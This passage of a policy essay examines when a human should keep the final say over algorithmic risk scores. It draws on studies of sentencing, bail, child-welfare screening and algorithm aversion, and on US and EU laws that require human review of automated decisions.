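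Judges might also have departed from the score because they knew something about the offender's risk that it missed. The researchers tested this with a second risk estimate, which did not help explain which offenders judges diverted. This is only weak evidence that judges had no such knowledge, because the estimate used only recorded facts and could not include anything a judge learned in court. The pattern by age is better evidence that judges had another aim, since they favored an age group that reoffends more. Most convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors also had a large part in these choices.

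The same freedom disadvantaged Black offenders, whose sentences were about 12 percent longer than those of white offenders in the same adjusted comparison. The tool did not clearly widen the racial gap across the state, although the data cannot rule out a relative increase of up to 12 percent in sentence length. But among the judges who responded most to its recommendations, the gap in sentence length grew by about 17 percent, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white offenders with high scores than toward Black offenders with the same scores.

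### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Research on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool seems to conflict on whether the tool or the workers who use it narrowed a racial gap. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues credit the workers in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which draws on interviews with hotline workers and on case data. As *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes it, decisions based on the tool's predictions would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. The calculation by Fogliato and colleagues in the last section is consistent with this, since the tool alone produced a wider racial gap than the workers did.

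One possible reason is the tool's data. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that its inputs depend partly on a family's past contact with public services, so families who have sought government help may get higher scores than similar families who have not. A worker who knows why a family has a long file can give it less weight.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, credit the tool with narrowing the racial gap in screening. They compared reports from before and after its introduction, using data from 2010 to 2020, and calculated scores for the earlier reports retroactively. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Higher risk explained some of this gap, but 6 points remained between reports with the same score.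 After the tool was introduced, the overall gap shrank by 31 percent, and the gap at a given score by 48 percent.

The racial gap narrowed most among high-risk reports, which are likely to trigger the mandatory flag that makes an investigation the default whatever the child's race. Before the tool, workers could look up most of the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. With the tool, the racial gap also varied less from worker to worker.

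The racial gap in removals from the home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent. To check that this was not part of a wider trend, the researchers compared reports where the tool could affect the screening decision with reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate, where it could not. The result was similar.

These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers using the algorithm with workers alone, while Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compare workers using the algorithm with the algorithm alone. If both are right, the gap was smallest when workers and the tool decided together, which would be complementarity on this one measure. The three arrangements still cannot be compared directly, because the studies cover different periods and the county never let the tool decide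 alone. To estimate the gap for the tool alone, researchers have to choose how many reports it would have selected and at what score, an exercise Rittenhouse and colleagues call purely theoretical.

A smaller gap is also not necessarily a better result, because an agency could close it by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating more white families for no reason. So Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at errors, using later removal from the home as the sign that a child had needed an investigation. Needless investigations and missed cases became less common for both Black and white children. This is reassuring, although caseworkers and courts decide on removals, and their decisions may also be biased. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county.

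A tool's effect may depend on where it is introduced. In a randomized trial in Colorado, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to a tool reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk reports.

### Discretion as equity or as bias

Appeals to other aims can hide bias. A judge who gives a high-scoring 20-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggested may be considering maturity, or may simply feel more sympathy for this defendant than for the last one. The court record shows the lighter sentence but not the reason for it. In Virginia, judges' departures from the tool favored young offenders and disfavored Black offenders, so anyone who defends the leniency toward the young by appealing to discretion also has to explain what to do about the disadvantage to Black offenders.

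A reasonable test of an aim is whether someone could state it as a rule, defend it in public and apply it to everyone it covers. Leniency for youth passes this test, and some states already have laws that call for gentler treatment of offenders under 21 or 25. Adding 12 percent to the sentences of Black offenders fails because nobody would propose it as a rule. But an aim that passes can still be applied unevenly. The Virginia results for age and race are separate, so they cannot show whether young Black offenders got as much leniency as young white ones.

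Discretion does not always widen racial gaps, so its effect has to be measured in each place. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would compound earlier injustice.

If an aim can be stated as a rule, it can also go into the algorithm's objective, where it would apply to everyone equally. The simplest way is to use different thresholds for different groups. Suppose a court imprisons older offenders at a predicted risk above 20 percent and younger ones only above 33 percent. By the formula in the first section, it accepts four needless prison terms to prevent one crime by an older offender, but only two to prevent one by a younger offender. It therefore treats needless imprisonment as twice as bad for the young, a ratio that people can see and dispute.

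Removing age from the score would be a worse solution, because the score would then understate young people's risk. The court would be lenient without knowing how much additional crime to expect as a result.

The triage framework can include other aims. Imai and colleagues allow for "regret" when a judge demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. In the earlier example, 70 percent of defendants like A would have had no new arrest if released. If each needless demand for cash adds a loss of 0.30, the expected loss from bail for A rises from 0.15 to 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.36. The expected loss from release is still 0.30. The judge should therefore now release A as well, even though the predictions are the same, because the calculation gives weight to treating a harmless person harshly.

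To write aims into an algorithm, someone with the authority to do so must first set the weights. With four possible bail decisions and three possible outcomes (no new arrest, a nonviolent one or a violent one), assigning a value to every combination of decision and group would take 324 numbers. The additive version still needs 24. When Imai and colleagues applied the framework to a randomized bail trial in Utah, whether judges did better with or without the risk score depended on the weights given to bail and to crime.

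A triage score also requires data on what happens under each decision, not just under release. Imai and colleagues could estimate this in Utah because judges ruled on paper files and the researchers obtained everything in them. In a court with live hearings, they would have missed whatever the judge saw and heard. They offer a way to evaluate decisions but did not build a working triage score for any court. For some aims, there is no data at all. For example, no database records how much an offender is to blame.

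When a person has the final say, even a well-designed objective produces only a recommendation. In Virginia, unemployment and being unmarried were among the main reasons Black offenders had higher risk scores. The state dropped such socioeconomic factors when it revised its risk tool in 2013, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that racial gaps in sentencing changed.

If aims are left to discretion, people who override a score need to give their reasons, and someone needs to compare the overrides across groups. Virginia asks judges for a written reason when they sentence outside the guidelines. But the diversion recommendation only widened the range of sentences that counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could ignore it without explaining. The reasons judges do give are often uninformative. In its annual report for 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission could not make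 out a reason in 337 of 1,677 sentences below the guidelines, and "judicial discretion" was among the reasons judges cited most often. Better explanations would help, but a 12 percent racial gap is visible only across thousands of sentences, each of which may look reasonable by itself.

The strongest case for discretion is mercy on grounds too rare for anyone to have set a weight in advance, such as when an offender is the only person caring for a dying parent. Such grounds resemble Meehl's broken leg, a fact too rare for a formula to include, except that they bear on the aims of sentencing rather than on the prediction. Leniency for youth is different because young offenders are common. More than a quarter of the offenders eligible for Virginia's tool were under 23, so the state could have decided openly how much their age should count.

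## The wish for control and the fear of blame

A judge may want the final say for reasons unrelated to the case at hand. They may value making the decision regardless of the outcome, believe, rightly or wrongly, that they predict more accurately than the algorithm, or expect to be blamed if something goes wrong. Each motive can produce the same record of ignored recommendations, but they call for different responses. Evidence that the algorithm is accurate may persuade a judge who overrates their own predictions, but it is irrelevant to one who simply wants to decide. A judge who fears blame may already agree with the algorithm, and will keep overriding it until the personal consequences of a mistake change.

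### What people pay to keep control

Economists try to separate these motives by putting a price on control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz did this in two steps in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). First, one participant could either keep the right to choose a project or hand it to a partner. Whoever chose the project also decided how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The first participant named the lowest effort from the partner at which they would hand over the right. At that level of effort, the participant was indifferent between two gambles, one from keeping control and one from giving it up.

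In the second step, the same people put a cash value on each gamble, now presented as an ordinary lottery with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money and risk would value the two gambles equally. On average, participants valued the gamble from giving up control about 17 percent more. At that rate, someone whose gamble under their own control was worth 10 francs would give up control only for a gamble worth about 11.70. Overconfidence does not explain the gap, because the odds were known, and no public could blame the participants.

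A follow-up in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), tested whether this value comes from a desire for independence from others, for power, or for self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. This suggests that people would also value control when the alternative is an algorithm, because refusing a machine's advice lets them rely on themselves even though it gives them no power over another person.

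In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) varied how much participants would earn by ceding control to an algorithm, and used the point at which each person switched to measure how strongly they preferred their own assessment. Telling people how well the algorithm performed made them more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control cost them money, so part of their reluctance had come from mistaken or uncertain beliefs about its accuracy. But people still used the algorithm too little, and the remaining reluctance could be a preference for control or a belief unchanged by the performance figures.

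People who keep control may also leave others worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. A language model that bargained better than people was available in three forms. As an adviser it proposed trades, as a coach it commented on the player's own proposals, and as a delegate it acted for the player. Players could act without it on any turn. The adviser was the favorite form for 44 percent of participants and the delegate for only 19 percent, but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains.

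The model's proposals were better than the players' own in all three games. But players who used the adviser or the coach changed or ignored those proposals and drifted back toward the trades people usually make. When someone used the delegate, even the players without its help gained, by 21.6 percent. The game is stylized, and the evidence that delegating benefited the individuals who did it was only suggestive. Participants also did not have to pay for the option they preferred, so their answers reflect both a desire for control and beliefs about who bargains better.

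The same wish appears in everyday life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about handing 45 kinds of task to AI agents. Many were happy for the AI to do most of the work as long as a person kept some oversight or the final authority. Respondents were less willing to hand over tasks in mental health, physical health and professional life than tasks in travel or communication. Willingness rose with trust in the agent and fell if people thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Trust and fulfillment correspond fairly well to the beliefs about accuracy and the taste for control that the experiments try to separate.

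In most of these studies, people were making decisions about their own money or lives. When a judge keeps control for its own sake, however, any additional errors harm defendants and the public rather than the judge. The wish for control may therefore explain why officials resist an algorithm, but it doesn't justify giving them the final say.

### The power to adjust a forecast

If people mainly want some control, a small amount might be enough to persuade them to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) by asking people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants had nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model based on the same facts. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people in a university laboratory, accurate forecasts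 earned a bonus of up to $5.

When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32 percent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did. Both groups that could change the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not, because more of them used the model.

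A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model. That share was 71 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people's belief in their own accuracy is a poor explanation for the jump from 47 to 68 percent. Participants with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

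Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, but had them choose between the model's estimate and another person's. Participants knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One prediction, picked at random, paid up to 15 francs. Even when participants could not adjust the estimate, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points.

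The contrast with the 32 percent in the earlier study suggests that much apparent distrust of machines is people's confidence in themselves. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) had already challenged the idea of a general aversion. According to Sele and Chugunova, 88 percent of participants in one of its experiments preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, although that algorithm was almost perfect. In earlier work by Dietvorst's team, most people chose an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. Many then abandoned it, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

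In the Swiss experiment, the average error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to accept the estimate and 18.0 when they could change it. People were also slightly less likely to adjust the worst estimates than the better ones (60 versus 64 percent), and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. Someone whose job is to catch an algorithm's serious errors should do the reverse. In their summary for the Oxford Business Law Blog, Sele and Chugunova conclude that keeping a human in the loop "is not a silver bullet."

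The loss of accuracy is small, and the study's design made it likely. Participants saw only the facts the model had and never learned how their predictions had turned out. A doctor who can question a patient is in a better position. Still, participants adjusted the model's predictions in 63 percent of cases, even though they had no information to add.

Designers therefore face a trade-off between getting people to use a model and keeping its accuracy. Let M be the model's average error, H the error of people who work without it, and A the error of people who adjust its output. Suppose that a share u₀ of people would use a fixed model and a larger share u₁ an adjustable one, while everyone else relies on their own judgment. The adjustable model then gives a lower average error if

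u₁ × (H − A) > u₀ × (H − M).

In the second Dietvorst study, u₀ was 0.47 and u₁ about 0.70, so H − A needs to be at least 67 percent of H − M. Adjustment is therefore worth allowing if it loses less than a third of the model's advantage over an unaided person. If unaided people were off by 25 percentiles and the model by 17.5, allowing adjustment would still be worthwhile even if people who adjusted the model were off by almost 20.

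But if an organization can apply the model's output directly, u₀ is 1, and letting people adjust the output helps only if they make it more accurate. The two experiments therefore don't conflict, because adjustment can be better than having people reject the model and still be worse than always applying its output.

Limiting adjustments to a few points works for forecasts but has no obvious counterpart in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a judge should release someone. Limited control may also mislead the people who have it. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were. This is useful for persuading staff to use a good model, but if the model were bad, their satisfaction would be a hazard, and they would look responsible for results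 they could barely change.

### What affected people want

People whose cases are being decided may want a human to make the decision even if the official would happily give up that role. Their reasons differ from the official's, since they gain no control when a judge or civil servant has the final say.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies, most of which found that people considered human deciders fairer than fully automated ones. This was partly because people thought a human would be easier to persuade and could consider things that nobody can quantify. But a decider who is easy to persuade may favor whoever argues best.

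A choice between a human and a machine leaves out cases where a human uses an algorithm. Yurrita and colleagues studied such a case with a scenario based on a system Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, then surveyed 223 others online. Some survey respondents read that an AI system would evaluate a reported property and that a warning letter would be sent based on its output. Others read that a civil servant would review the output and use their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. The versions also differed in the type of model and the source of its data.

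People rated the arrangement with a civil servant as more able and more benevolent, and further analysis suggested that they also saw it as having more integrity. Higher ratings of ability and integrity were associated with seeing the process as fair. The type of model and the source of data had no clear effect of their own.

Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a human working with an algorithm. In both, the human only supervised, checking either every output or those in which the system had low confidence, whereas in Yurrita's study a civil servant made the decision. People may therefore care whether a human makes the decision but be little reassured by human supervision, although the studies differ in too many ways to settle this. The stakes in the rental scenario were also low, and respondents judged a description rather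 than receiving a decision letter themselves.

Preferences also change with the question. Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them* reports Gabi Schaap's finding that people tend to drop their objections to algorithms in concrete situations, where they focus on what they stand to gain. *Ruled by robots* (2024) notes that people seem willing to give algorithms analytical tasks but are reluctant to give them social ones. But in its own experiment on how to redistribute money, a moral decision, a majority of participants preferred that an algorithm decide instead of a human, although people viewed the humans' decisions more favorably.

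People strongly support human involvement when asked about it in general terms. The Swiss participants were comfortable with technology, but when asked whether a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and over 30 percent chose 100. Yet the same participants' adjustments made the predictions worse on average. They may not have known this, or they may have been willing to give up some accuracy for oversight. An agency that wants the public to accept its decisions has to take such views seriously, but they are not evidence that human involvement protects anyone.

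### A recommendation as cover

Fear of blame is harder to study in a laboratory, where a bad forecast costs participants a few dollars. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky's bail law to test for this fear among judges.

Kentucky already had a risk tool, which added up points for things like missed court dates and pending cases. A pretrial officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of an arrest, described the case, and could mention whether the tool rated the risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided in a few minutes. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, and made no recommendation for people rated high. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

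The tool's calculations stayed the same. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction, judges who already knew the risk level should have carried on as before. Albright's alternative is that the recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and m the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let q be the chance that a defendant facing money bail stays in jail, and k the criticism the judge gets for jailing someone. A judge who considers only their own reputation demands money if p × m > q × k, or

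p > (q × k) / m.

This threshold is like the one in the first section, except that the costs fall on the judge. In an invented example where q is 0.5, k is 1 and m is 10, the judge demands money whenever the risk is above 5 percent. If the recommendation halves m, because the judge can point to the legislature when a release goes wrong, the threshold doubles to 10 percent, and the judge becomes more lenient even though their estimate of each defendant's risk is the same.

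We should probably expect m to be much larger than k, because a crime by a released defendant is visible and looks like the judge's mistake. When a defendant is jailed, nobody can observe whether they would have committed a crime if released, so nobody can prove that the judge was wrong. The selective labels problem therefore distorts judges' incentives as well as researchers' data.

Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, comparing cases that got the new recommendation with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50 percent among low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this increase may have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which she estimates they had previously used in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for that, she found that the recommendation alone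 raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases just below the cutoff for high risk. The recommendation also had an effect where judges could have learned almost nothing from the prediction. Among people with misdemeanor charges and no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation has an effect beyond the prediction behind it. They are weaker evidence that blame explains the effect, since Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to set policy, or followed the recommendation because that was easiest in a short phone call. In the abstract on the website of her employer, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright is more cautious and writes only that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions," which would cover these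 explanations too.

The argument that fear of blame influences decisions also rests on anecdotes. After New York changed its bail laws, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also cites research in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, which is consistent with a fear of scrutiny.

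A recommendation to release shields a judge from blame for releasing someone, but a recommendation to detain would leave that judge more exposed than no recommendation at all. A judge can also be protected from blame and still make the wrong decision. Kentucky's lenient group was made up of scores below 14 points, which covered 90 percent of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail. A cutoff that matched their existing practice would have been below 4 points. Either cutoff could be used with the same predictions, so whoever picks it can shift judges' decisions in either direction.

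### Blame without control

The Kentucky judges could share the blame with the legislature. In some other settings, the human operator gets all the blame when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, by shifting blame to the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the system did.

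Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. News reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Two days earlier, a routine test had left other valves closed, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

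The operators made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she argues that only they were blamed, although interface designers, managers and regulators had determined what the operators could see and do. She sees the same danger for people who supervise self-driving cars. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

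Using an algorithm exposes the human to blame in Elish's cases and shelters them from it in Albright's, probably because the jobs differ. A judge who follows a recommendation can easily name the authority that proposed it. A safety driver's whole task is to notice when the system is wrong, so every failure of the system is also a failure of the driver. If an agency tells hotline workers that a score is only advice and that they are responsible for catching its errors, it makes their position less like the judge's and more like the driver's.

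An organization can have its own reason for giving someone the final say, because a person who signs off on each decision protects the vendor and the managers from blame. This works whether or not the vendor and managers intended it, and even if the person has no time to check anything. The person's natural defense against blame is to do whatever will be easiest to justify afterward. Sometimes that means following the algorithm against their own judgment, and sometimes choosing the harsher option regardless of the algorithm's score.

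### Whether accountability requires a human decision

Many people defend human final say by arguing that someone must be accountable when the state jails a person or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, and that an algorithm cannot be. Both claims are hard to dispute, since nobody can dismiss a risk score or make it pay damages. But they show that a human must decide each case only if nobody except the person who decided it can answer for it. In most institutions, people can also be held accountable for cases they did not decide themselves. Kentucky's legislature chose the cutoff for the state's bail recommendation, and voters can hold legislators to account for the results even though no legislator decided any individual bail case.

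Deciding a case is not enough to make someone meaningfully accountable for it, as Three Mile Island illustrates. Blaming people does little to prevent the next accident unless they had the information and the power to avoid the last one. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could work around the tool's false zeros but could not fix the queries that produced them, so putting pressure on the people who maintain the software would do more good. If the purpose is to compensate a victim, it makes more sense to hold the organization responsible, because it has the money.

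Accountability for single cases can also miss the worst problems, such as the racial gap in Virginia's sentences. Each judge there answered only for their own sentences, but finding and correcting such a pattern requires someone who answers for the whole system.

The argument is stronger when accountability means explaining a decision to the person it affects and changing it if it is wrong. That requires a human who can look at the individual case, but that person could do so on appeal instead of making the first decision. An appeal is enough only if it comes in time. A wrongly refused payment can often be paid later, but days in jail or a delayed operation cannot be undone, so a human should be involved before such a decision takes effect.

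Responsibility for a system can be spread among so many people that no one answers for it. The vendor blames the agency's data, the agency blames the vendor's model, and both blame the legislature that set the policy. The remedy is to name in advance an official who answers for the threshold, the data and the error rates, which a statute can require. Adding a reviewer to every case would not fix the problem, and could give everyone else someone to blame.

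Some legal scholars cited by Yurrita and colleagues defend human intervention as a protection of human dignity. Evidence about accuracy or liability does not refute this argument. A person who may lose their liberty has some claim to the attention of another person who could decide otherwise, and a signature alone does not provide it. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of AI principles quoted by Sele and Chugunova, calls for a human to make the final decision in matters that affect someone's life or reputation, and for that decision to be "free and informed." A commissioner with a few minutes per hearing, or a reviewer who risks trouble for every override, can barely make such a decision.

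Making a decision and answering for it are most closely linked when no rule covers the case, as when a judge shows mercy for an unusual reason. There is no threshold or policy for anyone else to defend, and only the judge can explain the decision.

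## Laws that require a human decision, and reviews that change nothing

Sometimes a person has the final say simply because the law requires it. Such laws ask for very different things, and an organization can satisfy some of them with little more than a signature. Most make one of four demands:

- A human must make the decision. In California, only a licensed clinician may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary.
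- A human must review the case before a decision goes against someone. Georgia will demand this of health insurers from January 2027.
- A human must be able to exercise judgment, whether or not they use it. California hospitals will have to protect this ability from the same month.
- A human must be available afterward. European Union (EU) law lets people contest some automated decisions and ask for a person to step in.

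### Insurers may automate approvals but not denials

American health insurers conduct utilization reviews to check whether treatment is medically necessary, often before they agree to pay for it. Approval given before treatment is called prior authorization. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, cites KFF Health News data showing that Affordable Care Act marketplace plans denied 20 percent of claims in 2023. It also cites a survey of 93 large health insurers, in which 43 percent used or planned to use AI to process claims, and 26 percent used or planned to use it for decisions about benefits.

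State legislatures have begun to limit what software may do in these reviews, and the wording of five of their laws varies considerably. California's came first, and AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces its text. The others followed in 2026: the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026), the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) and the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026).

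| Law | What a human must do before a denial | What software may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician decides, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Assist, but not deny, delay or modify care | January 2025 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A clinician in the same or a similar specialty decides and signs written reasons | Carry out the initial review, but not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade | July 2026 (limits on AI) and January 2027 (rules for reviewers) |
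| Utah SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition, or consults a specialist who does, decides without relying solely on another source's recommendation | Assist, if the insurer discloses it | January 2027 |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | A competent licensed professional reviews and approves the denial | Assist, including with "expedited approvals" | January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A clinical peer participates in a review | Participate in the decision, but not supersede the clinical peer's judgment | January 2027 |

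California and Iowa require a clinician to make the decision, while Colorado may only require a clinician to approve a denial that software has proposed. Georgia requires only that a clinician take part. Utah prohibits relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Its rule does not mention AI, so it also covers advice from a colleague or an outside contractor. Iowa adds the most protection after a denial. The doctor who made the request can insist on a consultation within seven business days, and a reviewer who took part in the denial may not hear the appeal.

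All five laws restrict denials much more tightly than approvals. California draws the same line for people, since an insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request but only a clinician may refuse or modify it. (One sentence of SB 1120 reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could be read to cover approvals too, but it refers back to the rule on refusals.)

The best reason for this asymmetry is that a doctor has already judged the treatment necessary. An approval by software leaves that judgment in place, while a denial overrides it using records alone, even though the doctor has probably examined the patient. A wrong denial can also leave a serious illness untreated, whereas a wrong approval usually wastes money, though it can expose a patient to a needless operation. Under the threshold formula, an insurer that counts only its own costs will deny too often,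 because the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong denial.

The asymmetry also makes denials more expensive than approvals. Suppose a physician reviewer costs an insurer $150 an hour. A ten-minute review then costs $25, so refusing to pay for a $20 blood test would lose the insurer money even if the refusal were never overturned. But if the physician signs after one second, the review costs about 4 cents, and the insurer can profitably refuse almost any claim. The law therefore protects patients with small claims only if the physician spends meaningful time on the review.

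Automatic approval could free that time, since clinicians would no longer have to review routine requests. But the software then determines which requests they see, and a reviewer may suspect that something is wrong with a request simply because it reached them. Software can also harm a patient by leaving a request in a queue. California and Iowa restrict AI-driven delays as well as denials, whereas Colorado's requirement for human approval covers only denials.

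### Judgment that a clinician could exercise

California's AB 1979 concerns treatment, not payment for it. The April 2026 version would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on a decision aid's output and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of that version. By July, legislators had replaced this with a weaker duty. Hospitals, clinics and medical practices would have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise" such judgment, according to the board's later *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

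A doctor who approved every recommendation without thinking would have put the hospital in breach of the April wording, but under the July wording the hospital seems to comply as long as the doctor could have done otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) gives the weaker July wording for the final law. The association had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and ended up neutral.

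AB 1979 does bar healthcare providers from letting AI independently perform a clinical task that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or using AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. These prohibitions keep a professional involved but don't specify how closely that person must review the AI's output. The bill's author, Assemblymember Bonta, acknowledged this problem when arguing for it, citing a study in which advice from a biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 percent.

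Clinicians' ability to disagree with software depends on what happens to those who do. A companion bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for following or rejecting a decision aid's output. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override the output, rather than the output itself, caused the harm. This second rule was meant to prevent the shifting of blame that Elish describes. Newsom vetoed the bill. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered its standard of proof impractical and thought the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. California law will therefore protect clinicians' ability to disagree with software, but without the bill's specific protection against retaliation.

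### Corroborating a dismissal

SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day, will apply to California employers from July 2027. It bars them from relying "solely" on an automated system when deciding on discipline or dismissal. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and must drop the output if the human finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

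According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the law called for an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, who would have had to compile supporting information such as work samples or witness interviews. The final law also accepts such information, but the reviewer may instead use the data that produced the output, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). This weakens the check considerably. If a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity because a broken scanner missed half of the worker's parcels, a manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner's records will find that they match. Asking a supervisor or counting the parcels might expose the error.

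A manager who checks the same data the algorithm used could still notice a miscalculation or records that belong to somebody else. But if the data agree with the output, that is not new evidence that the worker performed badly, and treating it as new would count the same facts twice.

The law does help the dismissed worker object. The employer must disclose that it relied primarily on software, confirm that a human corroborated the result and name someone to contact. The worker can also ask for a description of the data the system used. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) puts the civil penalty for a violation at $500, so the incentive to comply may be weak, although the labor commissioner can also seek the worker's reinstatement. The law does not define "primarily relies," so employers may argue that software was only one factor and that they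 owed neither a notice nor a review.

### When a score counts as the decision

The word "solely" creates a similar difficulty in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

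On a narrow reading, Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human was involved at all. A lender could have an employee press a button after each credit score arrives, then claim that the employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision.

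The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank would not have one to give.

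Under the judgment, both a score's influence in practice and who acts last therefore matter. The judgment does not specify how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that a bank's staff rely too much on the score, because they may have reached the same decisions without it, as the commissioner in Dane County often did.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include many of the decisions discussed here, such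 as hiring, access to public benefits, and health insurance pricing.

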